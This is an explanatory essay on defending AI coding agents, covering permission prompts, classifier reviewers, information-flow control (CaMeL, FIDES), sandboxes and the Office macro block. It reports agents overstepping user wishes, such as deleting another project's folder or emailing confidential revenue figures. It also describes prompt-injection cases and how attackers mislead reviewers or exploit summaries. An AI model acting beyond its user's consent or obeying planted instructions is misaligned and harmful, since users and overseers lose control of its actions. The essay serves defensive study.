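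A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the permission prompt doesn't show what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some cases involved both.

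Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers were least likely to approve the reading of secrets or other sensitive files in this way, but 21% still often did.

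Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that awareness makes developers careless, but it gives little support to the idea that companies can fix approval habits by telling staff about more incidents.

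Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

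OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings permanently approved a command that started a second copy of the agent with its checks turned off.

Experience seems to encourage automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when it went wrong. Watching can catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it is little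 use against a command that sends a file of passwords to an attacker, because the command finishes before anyone can react.

### What an approval rate leaves out

When malicious calls are rare, a user's overall approval rate barely depends on whether they approve them. Suppose an agent shows its user 200 prompts a day and one call in 10,000 is malicious. The user will see a malicious call about once every 50 days. If they approve 9,700 harmless calls in that time, their overall approval rate is 97% whether they refuse the malicious one or allow it. Anthropic's 97% is therefore very little evidence of how well people resist attacks. Measuring that requires planting dangerous calls and counting the refusals, as Anthropic did with its testers.

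Suppose next that the user has a 20% chance of approving each malicious call. The chance that they refuse ten in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts on one person would take about 500 days at this rate, but an attacker who tries ten people once each has the same chance of getting at least one approval.

| Chance of approving one malicious call | Where the figure comes from | At least one success in 2 attempts | At least one success in 10 attempts |
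|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Assumption | 36% | 89% |
| 40.3% | Excessive actions in everyday tasks | 64% | 99.4% |
| 86.4% | Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation treats the attempts as independent. This is reasonable for ten people who don't know each other, but less so for one person, who might become suspicious after the first attempt or fall for the same wording every time. The 40.3% figure also comes from an agent that went too far on its own initiative, and an attacker might choose an action that is harder or easier to spot.

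Prompting users less often about harmless calls would leave the number of malicious calls unchanged. It would help only if users then read the remaining prompts more carefully, or if the software could safely decide the other calls without asking them. A sandbox can make some of these automatic decisions safer by limiting what a call can damage.

### Classifiers that answer for the user

Agent makers have begun to replace some permission prompts with a second model that reviews the tool call. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions and compares them with five commercial agents. It finds large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Yan's description of the findings, current products often make people choose between repeated approvals and an automatic review they cannot inspect.

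Anthropic's version is called auto mode. In the design that the company first described, a call goes through these stages:

1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project folder.
2. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else. Its instructions tell it to block the call if in doubt.
3. If it objects, the same model considers the call again, this time reasoning through the decision.
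4. If the second answer is also to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue to the classifier for a dangerous command, and text planted on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. Macro users, by contrast, saw the attacker's instructions on the same screen as the button. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent if they seem to contain a prompt injection.

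The second look reduces wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast classifier alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes, the share of actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

OpenAI released Auto-review for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. It uses a model to review actions that would go outside the agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user.

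| System | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, later version | 1,053 commands from the paid-tester study | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, later version | Attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |
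| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections of three serious kinds | 0.7% |

These tests use different material, so the table doesn't rank the two products. In the paid-tester study, however, people and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Given how badly the testers did, this is strong evidence that auto mode is safer than absent-minded clicking, but not that it is safer than careful review. Anthropic advised against replacing careful review with auto mode on important systems.

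With an 11% miss rate, at least one of ten independent attacks would still get through 69% of the time. With a 0.7% miss rate, that would happen about 7% of the time. Real attackers can also adapt. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of its three models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models with auto mode off, so the test could show little about how much the classifier helped. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review and 5.83% with it, which is better evidence that a reviewer helps.

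The classifier's mistakes on the 52 real cases are informative. In most of the ones Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" wants a tidier set of proposed changes, and may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. This is exactly what the user knows and the software does not. Outside researchers who tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests found that it missed most of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

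In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that it later became the built-in starting mode on every plan. A downloaded project can't use its own settings file to turn off the checks, because Claude Code starts in manual mode if the file contains such a setting. Word 2000 had no comparable defence when the UA control lowered its macro security.

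### Permission with boundaries

Clicking "Always Allow" can permit far more than the call that triggered the prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about prices, and the agent requests permission to search the sales folder. The user permanently allows the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, and the host doesn't show another prompt because the tool's name hasn't changed.

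Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a program called ConLeash to prevent this. It sits between the MCP host and the server and describes every call by four properties:

- the *input scope*, or where the call reads from;
- the *output sink*, or where the data goes;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- the call's effects, such as reading or writing.

ConLeash orders the possible values of each of a call's four properties from narrow to broad. It allows a new call without asking if none of the four is broader than in a boundary the user has already approved. For example, permission to read a folder would not cover deleting it, even if one tool did both.

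If the call crosses the boundary, ConLeash offers the user a choice of how broad a permission to grant. For a search, the options might be the current file, its folder, or the whole project. Users can also write rules in ordinary language, such as one against sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash translates these into formal rules that no later approval can override. It also tracks sensitive data as it passes between tools, so compressing a secret file doesn't make it acceptable to send.

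A language model works out the four properties, and an ordinary program then compares them with the user's permissions. The comparison gives the same answer every time, but it depends on the model describing the call correctly. The model also took 4.69 seconds per call in the researchers' tests, while the comparison took 8.2 milliseconds. Caching could avoid much of this delay.

The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and found that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went outside what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%), auto mode caught six, and granting each tool permanent permission caught none. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, which auto mode allowed because it treated local file operations as safe.

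The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. They acknowledge that auto mode is instead meant to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless. But a harmless type of action can still be one the user never agreed to, as with the deleted folder.

The user study had 16 participants and took each of them about an hour. Before it began, three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Each participant did three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choices of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The researchers varied which tasks were paired with each version and which version came first. In most tasks, the agent eventually did something it shouldn't have, such as e-mailing confidential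 revenue figures to outside contractors.

Participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary version. ConLeash's permissions all had boundaries, which makes the increase less worrying than it would normally be. They let 41.9% of calls proceed without a new prompt, and a call that crossed a boundary still produced one. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. Participants also wrote 48 rules for three tasks with a live agent, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

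This is promising evidence that people will choose narrower permissions if the software makes them convenient. But there were too few participants to establish how much harm the design prevents. People's choices and preferences also don't show whether they would refuse a dangerous call when the new prompt appears. ConLeash is designed for servers that may have bugs but are not malicious, so it does not address a server that hides what its tools do.

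Yan's study suggests caution about rules that users set in advance. One group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four broad types of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group let through more excessive actions than the people who were asked about each action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

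Timing may explain part of the difference. Yan's participants had to decide about deletion in general before the agent had deleted anything, and "ask" was a natural way to put off the decision. ConLeash's users chose among a few folders or recipients while looking at a particular request. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### When a prompt is worth showing

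Prompts are most useful for actions that are rare, specific and consequential. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous, a case where only the user can supply the missing information.

OpenAI applies this idea to Codex, which always asks the user before calling an MCP tool annotated as destructive. The rule is sensible, but it depends on an annotation that many tool developers leave out.

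Software can sometimes infer permission from what the user is already doing. Roesner and colleagues proposed this in 2012 as *user-driven access control*. For example, when someone picks a file to attach to an e-mail, the choice shows that they want the mail program to read that file. The program doesn't need to ask separately or have access to the rest of the disk.

An agent's host could treat some requests in the same way. If the user types a colleague's address and asks the agent to send her a report, that could count as permission to e-mail that report to that address. If the address came from a web page the agent had read, the host would ask the user for permission. Inferring permission from a sentence is harder than inferring it from a click in a file menu, because a sentence is less exact. Software can easily read too much into a request, as in the example of cleaning up a pull request.

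Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that decisions about permission depended on the details of the action, how well it fitted the task and where the agent was running. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who clicked "allow" 20 times may have been tired. They also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one command and ruling out an approach, because an agent that is only refused permission to delete a folder may try to empty it instead.

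A permission prompt also has to describe accurately what will happen. In the Quicken demonstration, a single code approved a whole batch of payments and could not show the customer that one was false.

None of these improvements helps if the user is away. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and its classifier has blocked too many calls, Claude Code ends the session because it can't ask anyone for permission.

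## Blocking by default according to where content came from

Software that knows where a page or file came from can decide many permissions without asking the user. Internet Explorer relied on this from the 1990s, but Office kept offering an "Enable Content" button for strangers' files until 2022. Security companies counted macro attacks before and after Microsoft removed the button, so the evidence of the change's effect is unusually good. Researchers have since designed similar rules for agents, which have to label pieces of text as well as whole files.

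### Security zones and the Mark of the Web

Internet Explorer assigned every page to one of five zones: My Computer, Local intranet, Trusted sites, Internet and Restricted sites. Users and administrators could list sites as trusted or restricted, and most other pages fell into the Internet zone. Each zone had its own settings for running scripts, loading ActiveX controls and downloading files, so a company's internal pages could do things that pages from unknown sites could not.

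At first, a saved file did not keep the zone of the page it came from. In 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 began storing the zone with the download. This label, called the *Mark of the Web*, is a small piece of hidden data attached to the file that contains the zone's number, such as 3 for the Internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Windows adds it to files such as browser downloads and e-mail attachments.

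The mark has an effect only if a program checks for it. Office uses it to decide whether to open a file in Protected View and whether to run the file's macros. SmartScreen, a Windows feature that checks the reputation of downloaded programs, reads it before a program starts.

A file can lose its mark, or never get one, in several ordinary ways:

- The user ticks "Unblock" in the file's Properties window, or an administrator removes the mark with a command.
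- Someone copies the file to a disk in the older FAT32 format, which can't store the mark.
- OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, copies the file to the computer automatically.
- The user opens a document from a OneDrive or SharePoint web page directly in the desktop version of Office.
- The file arrives inside an archive or disk image, and the software that opens the container doesn't copy the mark to the contents.

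Microsoft suggests that companies whose staff need macros open shared files directly in the desktop program, so at least one gap in the blocking is deliberate. Office can also block a company's own macros by mistake, because Windows may treat an internal file server as part of the internet when an employee reaches it by its IP address.

A zone identifies where a file came from but not who wrote it. A company that lists its SharePoint site as trusted also trusts everyone who can upload files there, including an attacker who has taken over an employee's account. A file from a trusted site may still carry a mark, but Microsoft told one administrator that Office blocks macros by default only if the mark specifies the Internet zone.

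### The 2022 macro block

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Administrators had been able to turn on this blocking since Office 2016. In a post quoted by SC Media, Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft said the reason for the change was that people who were warned about macros "could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button". The new banner has only a "Learn More" button, which opens an article about the danger.

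When a user opens a marked file that contains macros, current subscription versions of Office make these checks in order:

1. If the file is in a folder designated as a Trusted Location, Office runs the macros.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, Office runs them.
3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the change, Office runs the macros.
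5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

Only the last step was new. Office had previously shown the "Enable Content" button at that point unless someone had changed the settings.

A determined user can still close the document, open its Properties window, tick "Unblock" and open it again. An attacker can put those instructions in the document too, but they are harder to pass off as a normal part of reading an invoice, and following them takes the reader away from the attacker's text.

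The block reached preview users on 12 April 2022. Microsoft withdrew it in early July, citing user feedback that it did not describe and promising that the withdrawal was temporary. Ducklin (2022) concluded in *That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* that many companies relied on macros from risky sources and weren't yet willing to change how they worked. When Microsoft resumed the block on 27 July, it had rewritten its guidance on files from SharePoint and network shares, which suggests that the block had been catching companies' own documents.

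Companies on Microsoft's slower update schedules received the change between October 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and Project in August 2024. It does not apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

In April 2025, 29 years after announcing ActiveX, Microsoft also disabled all ActiveX controls by default in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio for Windows. These programs had been asking users whether to enable the controls. Patel (2025) explained in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* that attackers could exploit the prompt through social engineering or malicious files. Some disabled controls still appear as static pictures. Unlike the macro block, the new default also applies to files from inside the company. Users can restore the prompt in Office's settings unless an administrator has locked those settings.

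### How far macro attacks fell

Proofpoint, an e-mail security company, has published two similar figures for the decline, for different periods. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. This figure is based on campaigns that Proofpoint's analysts had examined, and it includes both VBA, the usual language for Office macros, and XL4, an older kind found only in Excel. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) reports just under 70 campaigns using VBA in October and just over 21 in June.

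Proofpoint's 2023 report used data from January 2021 to March 2023. It found nearly 66% fewer macro campaigns in 2022 than in 2021, and hardly any in early 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023).

Most ordinary users did not have the block until after June 2022, so it can't have caused the earlier fall by stopping attacks on their computers. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint said that criminals began looking for alternatives when Microsoft announced its plans, which it did in October 2021 for XL4 macros and February 2022 for VBA macros. If criminals were reacting to the announcements, that would also explain why the pause in July made no visible difference. Comparing two single months is risky, however, because one large group can change the totals. For example, XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because of the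 group behind Emotet.

IBM (2024) found that the volume of spam carrying documents with VBA macros fell by 93% from 2022 to 2023, with almost none after late March 2023. IBM counted e-mails and Proofpoint counted campaigns, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Both companies sell security services and were reporting their own data, which outsiders can't check. They have a commercial reason to stress new threats, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the disappearance of an old one, so their agreement is good evidence that malicious macros in e-mail became rare. Office's warnings about macros, which began in 1997, had not achieved this.

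### Where the attackers went

Attackers first responded by finding ways around the mark. An ISO file is a disk image, a copy of a whole disk that Windows can open like a folder. Windows marked the ISO file when the user downloaded it, but not the document or program inside, so a spreadsheet from a disk image still got the old "Enable Content" button. Attackers could also leave out the macro and put a malicious program in the disk image, often with a Windows shortcut (LNK file) to start it.

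By Proofpoint's count, campaigns using container files such as ISO and RAR rose from about 70 in October 2021 to nearly 200 in June 2022, and campaigns using shortcuts rose from fewer than 10 to just over 70. In November 2022 Microsoft fixed part of the problem with disk images, and prominent criminal groups largely stopped using them. Other software had similar flaws. Until a fix in late 2024, 7-Zip, a popular free archive program, did not pass the mark to files from an archive inside another archive.

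Most of the replacements for macros were short-lived:

| Method | How it worked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Disk images | The contents escaped the mark | 3% of the archives and containers IBM saw in 2023 were ISO files |
| Shortcuts | Started a program without a macro | Peaked in June and September 2022 |
| HTML smuggling | An attached web page built the malicious file on the victim's computer | Fell 96% in 2023, probably because of better detection |
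| OneNote files | Hid a malicious file in a page of notes | Nearly disappeared after March 2023, when Microsoft moved to block dangerous file types |
| Links and PDF files | Led the reader to a download | Grew in 2023, as companies can't block all links and PDFs |

Criminals also returned to a flaw in Office's equation editor, CVE-2017-11882, which IBM saw exploited in spam documents more often than any other flaw in 2023. Microsoft had fixed it in 2017, so the attackers were relying on people who had not installed the update.

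By 2025 many attackers were using ClickFix, in which a web page shows a fake error or fake CAPTCHA with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The visitor runs the command directly, so there is no marked document for Office to block. The fake prerequisites in malicious skills on ClawHub worked similarly.

It is much less clear whether the block reduced total harm. Between October 2021 and June 2022, VBA campaigns fell by about 50 a month, while campaigns with container files rose by about 130 and those with shortcuts by more than 60. The categories overlap, because a disk image may contain a shortcut, but there is no sign in these counts that criminals were sending less malware.

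The attackers had to work harder. TA570, a group that had relied almost entirely on macros, later tried up to six methods in a single month. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no technique had become the reliable standard that macros once were. But IBM still saw several campaigns by another group, TA577, infect victims with Qakbot, a program that has led to ransomware attacks.

Neither company measured how many computers criminals infected or how much money victims lost, so the published figures can't show how many infections the block prevented. It probably prevented some, because it almost eliminated an easy and reliable method of attack, and later fixes shortened the time attackers could use the methods that replaced it.

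### Labels that follow influence

To decide whether to block a macro, Office needs to check for the Mark of the Web only on the file that contains it. An agent's host has a harder problem, because a sentence in one e-mail can affect a tool call several steps later, even if none of the sentence's words appear in the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of untrusted data as well as from its content.

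*Information-flow control* is a method from the 1970s for tracking such influence. Software outside the model labels each piece of data according to its origin, and anything derived from that data inherits the label. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels on the call and its arguments. If untrusted data influenced a privileged call, the software refuses the call or asks the user. This addresses the danger that strangers' text will trigger privileged tools, and the software doesn't have to recognise malicious wording.

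### CaMeL and one e-mail request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines these labels with two language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request but not the e-mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with the reminder's subject and text already filled in.
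2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It fetches the last e-mail and records that the contents are untrusted.
3. The program passes the e-mail to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. The answer has to be in the form of an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same untrusted label, because it came from the e-mail.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

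Suppose the e-mail contains an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to an attacker. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't call a tool, and nothing it returns can add a forwarding step to the program. The attacker can still try to make the model return the wrong address for Bob, so the check in the fifth step is necessary.

Simon Willison had proposed the division into two models in 2023, without the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the division alone was not enough. If a user asked an assistant to send Bob a document and the address was in some meeting notes, an attacker who could alter the notes could replace the address and have the document sent elsewhere without changing the assistant's plan.

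The capabilities in CaMeL's name are tags that record where data came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities are permissions to use a file.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and reported that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this kind, including CaMeL, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. One reason is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return, so the privileged model has very little to plan with when a user asks it to do whatever is on today's to-do list.

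CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its policies. If they are too strict, users will see many approval requests and may start approving them without reading, while policies that are too loose will allow harmful calls even when the labels are correct.

The tracking can have gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private e-mail mentions a merger. If the e-mail does not mention one, the program never runs the line that would attach the label, so the "no" stays unlabelled even though it reveals that the e-mail does not mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL and argues that such guarantees hold "only where the tracking reaches".

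### FIDES and the price of a guarantee

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES gives every item two labels. The *integrity label* is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted item is untrusted. The *confidentiality label* lists the people who may read the item. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

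FIDES uses these labels to enforce two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data. With accurate labels, the confidentiality rule would have blocked the public pull request in the attack on GitHub's MCP server, however persuasive the planted issue was.

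These rules would stop an ordinary agent from acting on almost anything after it had read one e-mail. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the model that does the planning. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three e-mails and wants it sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model calls the mail tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
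2. The planning model asks a separate model without tools to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planning model calls the Slack tool, giving the colleague's name and the second variable. It chose both the tool and the recipient without reading the e-mails, so the integrity rule permits the call.

A hostile e-mail can still corrupt the summary, for example by getting the separate model to leave it blank. FIDES could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then it would block the user's request.

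Some plans depend on what an e-mail says, such as adding a calendar entry only if someone has proposed a meeting. In that case, FIDES can ask the separate model for a yes-or-no answer and show the planning model only that answer. An attacker could cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no leaves almost no room for new instructions. The planning model can also read the whole e-mail, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted.

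Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows how many injections succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
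| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables restored much of the performance lost to the rules, except in the travel tasks. But FIDES still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks, which the ordinary agent almost always finished. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables' names, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

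FIDES's result of zero successful injections depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks being tested. A company installing FIDES would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker could write to. FIDES also assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it offers no protection against tool poisoning.

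Kolluri and colleagues argue that task completion is an unfair measure, since ordinary agents often finish tasks only because someone approves their riskier calls. Labels can reduce the number of approvals by identifying calls that follow the rules and so don't need one. Even a basic version of this labeling cut approvals on AgentDojo by up to a third without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It needed as few as about half as many approvals as other agents, and it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to approve calls.

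If an e-mail contains ten jobs for the agent, Prudentia's main shortcut is to ask the user to vouch for the e-mail once instead of approving ten calls. FIDES then relabels the text as trusted. This calls for caution because if the user overlooks a planted instruction, the agent can follow it without another prompt, as Office could run every macro in a document after one click on "Enable Content". The researchers counted approval requests on tasks without attacks and assumed that users would grant them, so the results don't show how often users would vouch for a malicious e-mail.

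### Rules about dangerous combinations

A simpler approach is to forbid certain combinations of abilities. Willison's "lethal trifecta" suggests that an agent should never have private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world at the same time. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discussed that November in *Prompt injection*, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of the three, and changing things counts as equivalent to communicating.

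A host can apply such a rule by recording what happens in a session. Once the agent has read both a stranger's web page and a private file, the host turns off the tools for sending mail and posting messages. This is much easier than tracking every variable, because the host doesn't have to determine whether the page influenced a particular call. But it also blocks harmless messages, and an agent that handles customers' e-mail has to read strangers' messages, use private data and send replies.

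In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote rules of this kind in a logic language. For example, an agent may use the network to look up the weather, but not after reading sensitive local files. The system classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but did substantially worse without the rules about combinations and about whether tools behaved as described. This shows that checking each call separately is not enough, though 20 scenarios are too few to estimate how well the system would work in practice.

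Avoiding the trifecta does not make an agent safe from every attack. An agent with no private data can still delete a public web site if it reads strangers' text and has permission to edit the site. Archestra's *Secure Agent with Microsoft Foundry*, a vendor's guide, describes disabling tools when an agent handles untrusted content as a partial defence against one attack. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The patterns in that paper limit agents more broadly, deliberately preventing them from carrying out arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

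### How a summary loses the label

When an agent's session grows too long for the model's context, the host asks a model to summarise the earlier messages and replaces them with the summary. The host could distinguish which of the original messages came from the user and which came from tools. The summary is new text written by the model, with no labels to show whether the user or a stranger's document supplied a given phrase.

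A model's summary can lose the record of where its content came from, just as files can lose the Mark of the Web when software opens a disk image without copying the mark to the contents. An archive program can fix this by marking each file it extracts. But a summary mixes its sources, perhaps within one sentence, so the cautious solution is to treat the whole summary as untrusted if any source was. In a long session, that soon leaves the agent unable to take any consequential action. Asking the model to note its sources doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker's text can influence the notes too.

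*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how automatic summaries of an agent's context affect systems that decide its permissions from the user's request. In every automatic summarization observed in Claude Code and Codex, the host inserted the summary as a message from the user, so a permission system could mistake an attacker's data for the user's own words. In one test, the user had already named a payee, and a planted notice gave a different account. Permissions based on the summary usually allowed payment to the attacker's account, while permissions based on the user's original words never did.

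The researchers also proved a limit on any system that receives only text. The difference between the share of genuine records it accepts and the share of forged ones it accepts can't be larger than the statistical difference between the two kinds of record. If an attacker's invoice looks exactly like a normal one except for the account number, the system will accept it as often as it accepts genuine invoices. A better model can't overcome this, because the information needed to tell the two apart isn't in the text.

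Their remedy keeps the user's messages outside the model. Software authenticates each message when it arrives and later gives the permission system exact copies in their original order. The agent still works from the summary. If a message is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions for that request. None of the attackers' actions succeeded in 40 test episodes with this protection. The protection can't help when the user asks the agent to pay whichever account an invoice gives, because the user has left the choice of account to the document. In that case the software has to authenticate where the invoice came from.

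### What products use by late 2026

Microsoft has gone furthest in putting these methods into a product. In May 2026 it released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES labels all content and automatically carries the labels through tool calls, while most agents in use still rely on a warning in the model's instructions or a hand-written list of permitted actions. *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* reports that Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and for MCP.

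Coding agents separate content by origin in simpler ways. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that does not see tool results, and it depends on the host correctly identifying which messages came from the user. OpenAI has added a filter to Codex that addresses the problem with summaries. But when Fei and colleagues built their own version of the filter, forged records still got through if the attacker had placed them in files the agent could write to.

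MCP's openWorldHint annotation gives hosts only a rough idea of where data came from, because it applies to the whole tool. An e-mail tool returns messages from both colleagues and strangers, and FIDES would need a separate label for each message.

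## Running the code in a sandbox

CaMeL and FIDES protect a user only if their labels are accurate. A sandbox doesn't need labels, because it limits what code can reach no matter who wrote the code or what prompted it to run. Sun built a sandbox for Java applets in 1995. Attackers later escaped from it so often that the US government advised people to turn Java off in their browsers. Unlike Sun's sandbox, most sandboxes for agents rely on the operating system or a virtual machine to enforce the limits.

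### What an applet could not do

*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) examined the first browsers that ran applets. In Netscape Navigator 2.0, an applet could not read or write the user's files, and it was supposed to connect only to the server it had come from. Sun's browser, HotJava, was more permissive and showed the user a dialog when an applet tried most kinds of file access. Neither browser limited how much memory or processor time an applet used. Sun considered attacks that merely froze the browser a low priority.

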